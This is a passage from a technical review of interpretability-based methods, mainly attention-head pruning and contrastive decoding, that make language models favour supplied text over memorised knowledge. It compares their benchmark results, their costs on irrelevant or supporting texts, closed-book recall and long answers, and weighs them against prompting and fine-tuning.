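| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +58.1 | 84.5 → 54.1 | 85.4 → 55.6 |
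| Average | +35.2 | 83.7 → 50.1 | 78.8 → 43.6 |

All six models got worse, by 34 points on average. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing seven heads cut correct answers after an irrelevant sentence from 72.6% to 6.0%. GPT-2 XL had the worst trade-off, losing 36 points on irrelevant texts and gaining only 3 on conflicting ones.

CUB's average over all three kinds of text rose only from 77.5 to 77.9. That average weights conflicting, irrelevant and supporting texts equally, but a real retrieval system may return them in different proportions. If 5% of a system's texts contradicted the model, 20% were irrelevant and 75% supported the right answer, CUB's average changes would imply a loss of about five points. With the first two shares swapped, they would imply a gain of about five points. So on data like CounterFact, pruning helps overall only if conflicts are at least about as common as irrelevant texts.

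The measure counts an answer as kept only if it matches the one the model gives without any text. In one example from Hagström and colleagues, a Qwen 7B model must complete "The White Stripes originated in" after a sentence about a comic created in Denmark. Without any text, the model answers "Detroit". With the sentence, the unmodified model answers "Michigan", which is true but scores zero because it differs from "Detroit". After pruning, the model begins its answer with "C" and gives that token a probability of 94%. The correct-answer column confirms that true answers scored as zero don't explain the whole fall.

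On Natural Questions, pruning only slightly reduced the share of answers that the models kept after an irrelevant passage, from 23% to 21%. This is weak evidence that pruning is safe, because the unmodified models already changed most of their answers and the share had little room to fall. The irrelevant passages come from the same Wikipedia page as the real answer, which makes them much more distracting than a random fact. Tuning also selected fewer heads to prune for Natural Questions, an average of 4.5 compared with 15 for CounterFact, and pruning them brought no benefit on conflicting passages.

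DRUID, the fact-checking dataset, has only about 17 irrelevant items in its test set, so each answer is worth almost six points. Pruning reduced the number of answers kept from 12 to 3 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 7 to 3 in Qwen2.5 7B, while the other four models changed by at most one answer. The score also conflicts with the prompt's instruction to answer "None" if the model cannot judge the claim from the evidence. In one example, a model shown an irrelevant passage about Aristotle changed its verdict on a supposed quotation from "False" to "None", which counts as a failure even though it follows the instruction.

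PH3's memory mode, which prunes context heads, barely changed the scores on irrelevant texts. The average moved from 83.7 to 84.1 on CounterFact and from 22.8 to 22.9 on Natural Questions. Pruning memory heads made the models easier to distract, so the two modes do not have opposite effects on distraction.

### Texts that support the right answer

Pruning memory heads did little harm on average when the text gave the correct answer. The share of answers that followed such texts fell by 0.6 points on CounterFact, 0.5 on Natural Questions and 2.4 on DRUID.

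An experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests why. They gave GPT-2 XL two sentences, one with the true answer and one with a false answer, and the model chose the true answer 97.6% of the time. By blocking the flow of information from different parts of the prompt, they found that the model copied the answer from the supporting sentence instead of recalling it from the name of the country. If a true text makes recall unnecessary, a model can lose some of the heads that perform recall and still answer correctly.

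PH3's memory mode did more harm here, as expected if it removes heads that read the text. On supporting passages in Natural Questions, it lowered the average score from 59.6 to 50.2. Qwen2.5 1.5B fell the most, from 44.0 to 19.4. Similarly, Campregher and colleagues found that accuracy also fell when the text was true if they strengthened heads thought to favour memory.

The small average change on DRUID hides large changes in individual models:

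| Model | Supporting evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | −1.3 | +4.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +3.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −20.9 | +28.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | +13.8 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −8.4 | +26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −0.9 | −2.4 |

In five of the six models, one score rose and the other fell, probably because the expected answer is always "True" or "False" for supporting evidence but usually "None" for conflicting evidence. If pruning makes a model more likely to answer "None", its score will rise on conflicting evidence and fall on supporting evidence, even if it uses the evidence no better. The gains on conflicting evidence in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B should therefore be considered together with these losses.

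### Questions with no text

Pruning memory heads might damage closed-book recall. Jin and colleagues concluded from experiments on GPT-2 XL that early feed-forward blocks enrich the representation of a subject such as France. In their account, attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, then carry the associated answer to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. If memory heads carry "Paris" to that position, removing them should make the model less likely to predict "Paris", whether or not the prompt also mentions Rome.

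However, the model can still answer "Paris" after losing a memory head. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 9, and the head supplies 3 of it. With no text to support "Rome", the next-highest answer might have a logit of only 4. Removing the head would lower "Paris" to 6, which is still the highest. Other heads may also carry the same fact or compensate for the missing one, which would make the drop even smaller.

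The same arithmetic suggests that the model would lose weakly remembered facts first. If the correct answer leads by only 2, a drop of 3 is enough to change the answer. A test limited to world capitals could easily miss this, because models recall most capitals well.

Li and colleagues did leave their interventions on for questions without any text, but only when they were strengthening memory. JuICE did no harm on average, and most of PH3's average loss of three points came from Gemma:

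| Relation | Gemma, unmodified | With PH3 | With JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 94.1 | 84.3 | 94.1 |
| Official language | 96.9 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| Athlete's sport | 93.4 | 86.6 | 96.3 |
| Company headquarters | 64.2 | 44.3 | 65.8 |
| Company founder | 47.0 | 28.1 | 45.4 |
| Author of a book | 73.0 | 33.3 | 79.8 |

Gemma's average fell from 78.1% to 61.2% with PH3, while the average over the other five models fell by 0.4 points. Gemma's scores fell most on the three relations that the unmodified model knew least well, which fits the argument about weak memories. But those relations also have little in common with capitals, the relation used to choose the heads, so the table is consistent with either explanation.

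JuICE's better result is partly due to its head selection, which takes prompts without conflict into account. The protection held up fairly well when Li and colleagues reworded the prompts. Average accuracy without a conflict changed from 74.3% to 73.5% in Gemma, from 77.5% to 80.2% in LLaMA2-7B and from 83.8% to 84.1% in Llama 3. Some individual losses were larger. For example, accuracy on capitals in Gemma fell from 94.6% to 85.9%.

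These results do not show what happens when the goal is context faithfulness, because an intervention that strengthens memory is the least likely to harm recall. A harder test is to weaken the memory heads and then ask the model a question without giving it any text to draw on. Jin and colleagues did not run this test, and Hagström and colleagues report closed-book accuracy only for unmodified models.

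The closest available evidence is the accuracy on irrelevant CounterFact texts, where the model has to answer from memory. The average drop from 78.8% to 43.6% could mean that pruning weakened recall, that it made the models copy from the irrelevant sentence, or both. Running the pruned models on the same questions without the sentence would separate these causes. If Qwen2.5 7B then answered most of them correctly, its drop to 6.0% would be due to distraction, whereas continued failure would mean it had lost access to the facts.

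### Fluency and other abilities

Jin and colleagues mention that the heads they prune might also help a model capture long-range relationships in a text, and they suggest gentler interventions as future work.

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text. If the model gives probability $p_t$ to the token that actually comes at position $t$ in a text of $N$ tokens, then

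$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) measured the perplexity of heavily pruned models. They wanted to stop models from reproducing passages of their training data word for word, which can expose private or copyrighted text. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 16, 32 or 50 tokens, reproduced the same number of following tokens exactly.

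They did not look for heads that cause memorisation. Instead, they trained a mask, much as Zheng and Shi did, to find the heads that a language benchmark did not need. Training minimised

$$\max\big(0,\; L_{\text{pruned}}-L_{\text{original}}\big)+\lambda\sum_{h}\sigma(\alpha_h),$$

where $L$ is the average prediction error on the benchmark, $\sigma(\alpha_h)$ is close to 1 when head $h$ is firmly on, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pressure to switch heads off. The first term penalises pruning only if it makes prediction worse than in the original model.

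The table gives the results for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column shows how many passages the model reproduced from a 32-token opening.

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity | Memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 → 9.16 | 5,540 → 473 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 → 7.32 | 20,000 → 2,875 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 → 6.73 | 20,000 → 3,500 |

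Across all settings, including those using a second benchmark, LAMBADA, the number of memorised passages fell by 44% to 94%, while performance on the guiding benchmark stayed about the same or improved. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on it fell from 78.1% to 77.6% after 244 heads were removed.

The damage depended heavily on which heads were removed. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 729 heads at random from GPT-2 XL, its perplexity on WikiText-103 rose from 10.08 to about 147. The number of memorised passages fell to 330, lower than when they removed the chosen heads, because a model that can barely write cannot reproduce memorised text either. A drop in memorised output can therefore be a symptom of general damage, including in tests of knowledge conflicts.

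These results show that a model can lose many heads and remain fluent, but they don't show that it keeps its other abilities. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark that guided the pruning. They trained and tested on separate portions of the same source, so the improved perplexity may partly reflect adaptation to Wikipedia's style. They say their benchmarks may not reflect abilities such as factual recall and long-context reasoning.

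The findings also give a reason not to treat perplexity as a test of memory. Pruning GPT-2 XL cut the average lead of the most likely token over the second from 7.68 logits to 3.86 on memorised passages, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other passages. The perplexity score did not reflect how much confidence the model had lost in what it had memorised.

Lost facts could go unnoticed in the same way, because most words in ordinary text don't depend on recalling a particular fact. Suppose pruning makes the correct token 20 times less likely at one position in a hundred and changes nothing elsewhere. The average cross-entropy would rise by 0.03, and a perplexity of 10.08 would become about 10.39. Perplexity could therefore change little despite a serious loss of recall, so closed-book accuracy needs a separate test.

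Zheng and Shi tested other abilities more directly, though their intervention makes a model copy less from the text. They removed the 80 heads found by their mixed search, then gave the model several worked examples in the prompt and asked it to continue the pattern. The tasks were correcting spelling, translating words and applying a mapping defined by the examples. They found no notable damage. The test suits their purpose well because removing heads that copy from the prompt could easily have destroyed the model's ability to learn from examples in it.

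Removing the same 80 heads also left the recall of ordinary facts intact. This is partly a result of tuning, because Zheng and Shi had considered harm to ordinary prompts when they chose that number. Their approach is sensible, and PH3 could adopt it by including closed-book questions in the data used to choose how many heads to prune.

### Intervening only when there is a conflict

Many of these losses matter only if the heads stay pruned all the time. A gate could instead switch the intervention on only when the text conflicts with the model's memory. The simplest gate keeps the intervention off whenever there is no text, which fully protects closed-book answers. It doesn't prevent the loss on irrelevant texts, which is the largest measured loss.

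Detecting a conflict is difficult. One could compare the model's answers with and without the text, but if the model ignores the text and says "Paris" both times, the answers won't differ, and this is the case that needs the intervention. Comparing the pruned model with the unmodified one would catch such cases, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever pruning causes irrelevant text to distract the model.

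Another option is to have the model judge whether the text is relevant and prune the heads only when it classifies the text as relevant. In the judgements that Hagström and colleagues collected, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct correctly classified 99.9% of the irrelevant CounterFact sentences as irrelevant, but it also classified 89.3% of the conflicting ones that way. This gate would therefore prune the heads in only 10.7% of the conflicts. Even if pruning worked every time in those cases, the share of answers following the conflicting text could rise only from 25.9% to 36.6%, compared with 84.0% when the heads are always pruned.

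A different model could judge the context. Command A, a commercial model designed for retrieval systems, classified 99.9% of both the conflicting and the irrelevant CounterFact sentences correctly. On Natural Questions, it recognised only 37.7% of the irrelevant passages, and the best of the six models tested recognised 59.4%. A gate would still let through many of the irrelevant passages that a search over related documents is likely to return.

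CUB also includes COIECD, a form of contrastive decoding with a built-in conflict detector. It changes the model's output probabilities instead of its heads. At each word, it checks for signs of a conflict and adjusts the prediction accordingly. It is meant to improve faithfulness without harming answers when no conflict exists, but on CounterFact it did not achieve both in any of the eight models tested. In seven of them, either the score on conflicting texts rose and the score on irrelevant texts fell, or the reverse. In Qwen2.5 32B, for example, the score on conflicting texts rose from 77.6 to 96.5, while the score on irrelevant texts fell from 77.2 to 58.5. In the eighth model, neither score changed.

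## Do the effects hold in open-ended and long answers?

There appear to be no published tests of PH3 or JuICE on long answers. The closest evidence comes from related work on attention heads in summarisation, multi-step reasoning and answers based on retrieved documents, where switching heads off did more damage when the model wrote more. The large gains in longer text came from methods that also retrain the model or change how it chooses words.

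### Why a longer answer is a harder test

Researchers usually choose which heads to prune or rescale by their effect on the first word of an answer, such as the choice between "Rome" and "Paris". But the intervention normally acts on every token the model writes, so in a paragraph, unlike a one-word answer, it also affects grammar, the order of the points and any inference that joins two facts.

A model writing a paragraph also has more chances to fall back on memorized facts. Given a text that says Rome is the capital of France, it might write, "The capital of France is Rome, which lies on the Seine." Rome comes from the text, but the Seine comes from what the model memorized about Paris, and first-token scoring would miss that error.

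Small error rates also add up. If each token has a probability $p$ of introducing an error, and errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one error in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Error rate per token | 1 token | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 87% |

An intervention that raised the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5% per token would be hard to detect in one-word answers, but it would raise the share of 200-token answers containing an error from 18% to 63%.

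The independence assumption is unrealistic, because a model's earlier words become part of its context and it may build on a mistake. If errors cluster this way, then for a given average error rate, fewer answers contain an error, but those that do tend to contain several. One way to study this is the method in *IUQ* (2026), which questions the model separately about each claim in a long answer, without showing it the answer. If the model then contradicts the claim, it probably made the claim up to fit what it had already written.

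*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of short and longer outputs. The researchers masked retrieval heads, which copy words from the prompt into the answer, by setting the heads' outputs to zero. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified these heads by measuring how often each one copies the right words when a model looks up a fact in a long text. Gema and colleagues tested Llama3-8B-Instruct on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several separate facts. The model had the relevant documents and answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

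| Heads masked | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 69.8 |
| 10 retrieval heads | 51.5 | 59.9 |
| 50 retrieval heads | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| 100 retrieval heads | 38.9 | 23.3 |
| 100 random heads (average) | 48.3 | 44.8 |

Writing out its reasoning raised the unmodified model's score by 11 points but lowered it by almost 16 when 100 retrieval heads were masked. This may be because the model needs these heads to look back at its earlier steps. But masking random heads also lowered the score more when the model wrote out its reasoning (25 points) than when it answered directly (10 points). Longer outputs therefore seem more sensitive to masking even when the masked heads have no special role in copying.

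This experiment weakens the model's use of the text, so it does not show what would happen when PH3 prunes memory heads. But the number of heads is comparable, since PH3's usual 5% would be about 51 heads in this model.

### How researchers score long answers

In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) call an answer unfaithful if even one sentence contradicts the supplied documents or cannot be verified from them. This definition covers details the model invents as well as conflicts between the documents and what the model memorised.

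One common method, claim-level entailment checking, splits the answer into statements and uses a second model to decide whether the documents support each one. Huang and colleagues use a checker called MiniCheck and report the average share of supported statements. The method shows where an answer goes wrong, but the checker makes its own mistakes, and these also add up.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared five open models with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. The best model disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the worst on up to 29%. If a checker wrongly rejected 10% of supported sentences, and its errors were independent, it would flag 57% of eight-sentence summaries in which every sentence is supported.

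People can be too lenient when they give one verdict on a whole text. Zhang and colleagues found that, across four datasets, 2% to 40% of the summaries annotators had marked as faithful contained at least one sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator reviewed 78 of the rejected sentences and found 61 unfaithful. They conclude that people tend to accept a summary when most of its sentences are right.

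The two methods can disagree noticeably. Human raters judged 87.5% of answers from Huang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model to be fully supported, while MiniCheck marked an average of only 83.8% of the statements in an answer as supported. If the answers are the same and weighted equally, the share of fully supported answers cannot exceed the average share of supported statements. Either the raters were lenient, MiniCheck was strict, or the answers people rated were easier than the full set.

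A third method uses a language model to compare two whole answers and pick the more truthful one. This costs little and allows for differences in wording, but the model's choice may depend on the order of the answers or how the prompt labels them.

All these methods can reward verbatim copying. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) examined six models' answers to 839 questions in RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported passages. Models that copied more from the source had fewer unsupported passages. A measure of overlap with the source rewards copying directly, and a model that pasted in the whole document without answering the question would also get a perfect score from an entailment checker. This matters for interventions that strengthen copying heads, because they may raise scores through copying alone.

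Completeness, fluency and repetition therefore need their own scores. A model can avoid unsupported claims by repeating one supported sentence. *LongCrafter* (2026), a study of training data for long documents, scores helpfulness, logic, faithfulness and completeness separately. A model can also avoid errors by refusing to answer, so *RAGognizer* (2026) reports its model's refusal rate as well as language quality and relevance.

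Word overlap with a human-written reference doesn't show whether a summary is faithful to its source. Gema and colleagues masked 50 retrieval heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct and asked it to summarise BBC articles from the XSum dataset. The summaries' score on factKB, a model trained to check factual consistency, fell from 47.6 to 26.0, while ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference summary, changed from 19.9 to 20.1.

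### Masking heads in a second copy of the model

Gema and colleagues' method, DeCoRe, makes use of this damage. It leaves the heads of the main model unchanged and masks the retrieval heads in a second copy. It then favours words that the main model finds more likely than the damaged copy does. Written in terms of probabilities, the rule is

$$p(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p_{\text{main}}(x)^{\,1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{masked}}(x)^{\,\alpha}}.$$

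The strength $\alpha$ equals the entropy of the main model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Here is an invented example in which the entropy is about 1:

| Next word | Main model | Masked copy | DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Paris | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Other | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

"Rome" depends heavily on the retrieval heads, so the rule shifts probability from "Paris" to "Rome". If the main model instead gave 99% of the probability to "the" and the rest to one other word, $\alpha$ would be only about 0.06 and the rule would barely change the probabilities. The method thus mostly leaves predictable words alone, which should help keep long answers grammatical.

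The table shows the results for two models. IFEval measures whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as writing more than 400 words.

| Test | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Llama3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| XSum, factual consistency | 47.6 → 66.1 | 61.3 → 65.5 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 19.9 → 19.5 | 22.4 → 21.9 |
| MuSiQue with documents and written reasoning | 69.8 → 74.5 | 74.4 → 74.9 |
| IFEval, all instructions followed | 70.2 → 68.4 | 77.5 → 78.6 |

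The gain in factual consistency is large in the smaller model. Context-aware decoding, a form of contrastive decoding that compares predictions with and without the document, scored slightly higher on factual consistency in both models (67.2 and 65.6) and needs no list of heads. XSum is also a limited test of long answers, because its reference summaries are single sentences.

Gema and colleagues also found that DeCoRe slightly lowered entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, in longer outputs. On MuSiQue with documents, entropy averaged 0.29, compared with 0.30 for other methods. They treat this as a sign of reliability because correct answers tended to have lower entropy. But low entropy is weak evidence of good prose, since it can also occur when a model is stuck repeating a phrase.

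Huang and colleagues extended the idea in a method called RHIO. They first confirmed that masking more retrieval heads made Llama-2 models less faithful on CLAPNQ, a set of questions with paragraph-style answers, while masking randomly chosen other heads had no significant effect. The answers here are fairly short too, typically two or three sentences according to *CoCoA* (2025).

RHIO masks 100 retrieval heads only when generating realistic bad answers for training. The model learns to write a good or a bad answer depending on a marker at the start. When it answers a real question, a contrast rule favours words that are more likely under the "good" marker than under the "bad" one. Across five datasets, the share of supported statements from Llama-2-7B was 73.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, 80.0% after training on both kinds, and 82.4% with the contrast rule added.

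RHIO's answers were better supported but less complete. On questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, the share of supported statements rose from 73.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.5% with RHIO, while the share of reference claims that the answers covered fell from 47.9% to 42.1%. Both RHIO and DeCoRe show that knowledge of retrieval heads can help in longer text, but neither changes the heads of the model that writes the final answer.

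### Strengthening copying heads during generation

AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN) changes the working model directly, without contrasting two predictions. *ReDeEP* (2024) introduced it together with a detector that gives each token a hallucination score. The score rises when late feed-forward layers add a lot of memorised information and falls when copying heads draw on the supplied text. If the score passes a threshold, AARF multiplies the outputs of the copying heads by a factor above 1 and those of selected feed-forward layers by a factor below 1. On RAGTruth, these factors were 5 and 0.2.

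An analysis of Llama2-7B's hallucinated answers motivated this design. In 77.5% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the heads had attended to the relevant part of the document. The model had apparently found the right information and lost it in later processing, so strengthening the copying heads might preserve it.

The test covered question answering, news summarisation and writing from structured data, so it is more relevant to ordinary use than a test on capitals. GPT-4o compared answers with and without AARF, and *ReDeEP* concludes that the method reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". But the judge's prompt labelled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline", listed AARF's first and discouraged ties. Truthfulness was the only criterion, so an incomplete or repetitive answer could win.

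AARF's effect may come more from the feed-forward layers than from the heads. The detector for RAGTruth used one copying head and ten feed-forward layers in Llama2-7B, and three heads and 30 layers in Llama3-8B. AARF's formulas use the same symbols for the selected components, which suggests that AARF changes the same ones. A test that strengthened only the heads would show which contributes more.

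The detector that triggers AARF is also imperfect. On RAGTruth, it scored a hallucinated answer from Llama2-7B higher than a truthful one in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. AARF will therefore sometimes interfere with accurate text and miss some errors.

Later work on these internal signals has moved towards detection and training. *SEReDeEP* (2025), *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *FACTUM* (2026) all propose detectors; *FACTUM* detects false citations in long answers. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses an internal estimate of hallucination risk as a training reward. On RAGTruth, this lowered the share of answers with unsupported claims by 3.3 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with an earlier training method. These gains come from training, so they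 don't show that strengthening heads during generation works.

### Long documents, short answers

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, modified heads without adding a decoding rule or changing the feed-forward layers. They looked for contextual heads, which give the most attention to the relevant document while the model answers. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only five of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

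A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each token it can read. Zhu and colleagues trained two extra vectors for each head, $\mathbf{d}_Q$ and $\mathbf{d}_K$, to increase attention to the relevant document. When the model runs, they add these "focus directions" with strength $\alpha$:

$$\text{attention}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(\mathbf{Q}+\alpha\mathbf{d}_Q)(\mathbf{K}+\alpha\mathbf{d}_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{F}}\right),$$

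where $\mathbf{Q}$ and $\mathbf{K}$ hold the queries and keys, and $F$ is the length of each vector. Training requires labels for the relevant document, but later use does not.

In the first test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct received 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. Changing 20 heads with $\alpha=0.3$ raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%, the best result among the settings tried. A much stronger change, to 100 heads with $\alpha=1$, reduced accuracy to 3.1%.

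The gains mostly disappeared on HELMET, a benchmark of long-document tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that focus directions raised the average score of all five models with inputs of 32,000 tokens, and of three models with 64,000. However, they counted the best of four settings for each model, including two with a negative $\alpha$, which steers attention away from relevant text. One of the five improvements at 32,000 tokens was 0.04 points and came from a negative $\alpha$.

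When every model used the same setting (ten heads and $\alpha=0.2$), the overall score rose by an average of 0.2 points at 32,000 tokens and by less than 0.1 at 64,000. Only the three instruction-tuned models attempted questions about long documents, and their scores on these fell by an average of 1.0 points at 32,000 tokens and 1.6 at 64,000.

Even these results concern long inputs more than long outputs. Zhu and colleagues scored most tasks by matching short answers, ranking passages or choosing labels, and left out the HELMET tasks that need a model to judge the output, such as summarisation.

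In a long summary, the relevant passage also keeps changing. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared sentences in summaries of novels with the attention of the open model Qwen 3.5 9B. In 63% of cases, the sentence described the chapter that received the most attention, and the match was poorer in longer novels. An intervention that helps a model find one document for one answer may not help it move through a book in order.

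### What PH3 and JuICE would face

PH3 and JuICE have neither AARF's trigger nor DeCoRe's adjustment for uncertainty, so they would act at full strength on every token of a long answer. JuICE would also need two passes for each new token, because each added token changes the model's input. Its first pass is meant to record how the heads behave without intervention, but after the first token, the input to that pass would include text generated under the intervention.

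A first test could use the existing NQ-Swap data, on which Li and colleagues ran both methods with short answers. Researchers could ask for a paragraph instead and count the claims that follow the passage, the memorised fact or neither. It would be especially useful to look for details that fit the memorised answer, such as a mention of the Seine in a paragraph that has just named Rome as the capital of France.

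## Is it better than a good prompt, contrastive decoding or fine-tuning?

In models with up to 13 billion parameters, PH3 on its own does about as well as a plain instruction or contrastive decoding. A carefully chosen prompt beats it on most of CUB's measures. PH3 works best when combined with an instruction, and the combination usually works better than either one alone.

### How the alternatives work

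The easiest alternative is to add an instruction to the prompt. Jin and colleagues used "Please answer the question based on the given context, ignoring your internal memory."

Context-aware decoding, or CAD, is the standard form of contrastive decoding. It favours words that the document made more likely:

$$p(x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{with}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}(x)}{p_{\text{without}}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

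Setting $\alpha=0$ changes nothing. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 45%, "Rome" 40% and other words 15% with the document, and 90%, 1% and 9% without it. With $\alpha=0.5$, the rule raises "Rome" to 83% and lowers "Paris" to 10%.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Hagström and colleagues adapted a method called KAFT, which trains a model to follow relevant texts, even false ones, and to keep its own answer when the text is irrelevant or missing. Only about 6% of their training examples contained a false text.

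### PH3 against a prompt and CAD

Jin and colleagues compared these methods in eight models. The table shows average context use, in per cent, with equal weight for each model.

| Dataset | Unmodified | Prompt | CAD | PH3 | PH3 and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, single sentence | 50.3 | 85.3 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 98.4 |
| Capitals, passage | 39.6 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 69.2 | 80.6 |
| Country of a city | 62.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 95.6 |
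| Official language | 72.7 | 84.9 | 89.4 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| Continent of a country | 71.5 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 79.5 | 92.8 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that PH3 significantly outperforms the other methods. That holds on average for capitals, the relation they used to find the heads. On the three new relations, CAD has a higher average than PH3, and the one-sentence instruction also has a higher average than PH3 on continents.

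The ranking also changes from model to model. On single sentences about capitals, LLaMA2-7B followed the text at similar rates with the prompt (96.6%), CAD (95.5%) and PH3 (97.4%). LLaMA2-13B followed it 100% of the time with the prompt but only 92.1% with PH3.

The prompt worked less well on passages. In LLaMA2-7B, it lowered context use from 4.0% to 2.2%, while CAD raised it to 70.6%, PH3 to 73.4%, and PH3 with the prompt to 85.3%. In LLaMA2-13B, however, CAD reached 98.8% on the same passages, compared with 75.9% for PH3.

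Adding PH3 to the prompt helped much more consistently. The combination beat the prompt alone in 34 of the 40 pairings of model and dataset, tied in two, and trailed by at most 1.2 points in the other four. This is the strongest evidence for head pruning in the comparison. But Jin and colleagues did not combine the prompt with CAD, so it's unclear whether pruning complements a prompt better than CAD would.

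### Answering from retrieved passages

Jin and colleagues also tested three models on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. They report that PH3 improved recall by an average of 6.2 points, but the figures for each model show that this is the gain from PH3 and the prompt together:

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | OPT-2.7B | Average gain |
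|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.6 | 54.8 | 51.4 | |
| Prompt | 47.6 | 57.4 | 54.1 | +2.4 |
| CAD | 44.5 | 55.0 | 50.2 | −0.7 |
| PH3, 5% of heads | 49.4 | 56.3 | 54.0 | +2.6 |
| PH3, 3% of heads | 52.2 | 58.6 | 55.4 | +4.8 |
| PH3, 3% of heads, and prompt | 54.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 | +6.2 |

PH3 alone gained 4.8 points, twice as much as the prompt. Most of its lead came from GPT-2 XL, where it beat the prompt by 4.6 points, compared with 1.2 in GPT-J and 1.3 in OPT-2.7B. Pruning 5% of heads instead of 3% reduced PH3's average lead over the prompt to 0.2 points.

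CAD's poor result fits other evidence from ordinary questions. Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, gave Flan-T5 11B passages that contained the answer. CAD lowered its accuracy from 57.8% to 47.6% on Natural Questions and from 79.4% to 66.1% on TriviaQA. One likely reason is that CAD penalises any word the model would have chosen without the passage, even if the passage also supports it.

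Zhao and colleagues instead contrast a relevant passage with an irrelevant one. If $\mathbf{z}$ holds the model's logits without a passage, and $\mathbf{z}^{+}$ and $\mathbf{z}^{-}$ hold its logits with the relevant and irrelevant passages, their method chooses words from

$$\text{softmax}\big(\mathbf{z}+\alpha(\mathbf{z}^{+}-\mathbf{z}^{-})\big).$$

When $\alpha$ varied with the model's confidence, Flan-T5 reached 63.2% on Natural Questions and 80.1% on TriviaQA. Contrastive decoding can therefore help on ordinary questions, but this version runs the model three times for each word.

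### CUB's comparison

Hagström and colleagues chose their prompts more carefully. For each dataset and type of model, they prepared 11 or 12 prompts, about half written by people and the rest by chatbots, and used validation data to pick one for each model. The next table shows BCU scores for Qwen2.5 7B.

| | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | Natural Questions, conflicting | Natural Questions, irrelevant | DRUID, supporting | DRUID, conflicting |
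|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.0 | 79.0 | 65.6 | 25.3 | 91.8 | 23.6 |
| Tuned prompt | 97.8 | 81.3 | 66.5 | 31.2 | 94.9 | 13.8 |
| PH3 | 96.3 | 16.7 | 63.6 | 25.3 | 83.4 | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.4 | 85.0 | 68.8 | 41.7 | 86.4 | 1.8 |

On CounterFact, the prompt matched PH3's gain on conflicting texts without making the model easier to distract. On Natural Questions, the prompt did slightly better than PH3 on both kinds of text. PH3 did better only on DRUID's conflicting evidence, where the expected answer is usually "None", and it did worse on supporting evidence.

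The averages over the six models with up to 7 billion parameters show a similar pattern. The table also includes COIECD, the contrastive method designed to detect conflicts.

| | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | Natural Questions, conflicting | Natural Questions, irrelevant | DRUID, supporting | DRUID, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 50 | 84 | 53 | 23 | 79 | 30 |
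| Tuned prompt | 97 | 74 | 55 | 25 | 80 | 26 |
| PH3 | 85 | 50 | 52 | 21 | 77 | 38 |
| Fine-tuning | 75 | 84 | 53 | 30 | 81 | 10 |
| COIECD | 41 | 83 | 52 | 26 | 77 | 30 |

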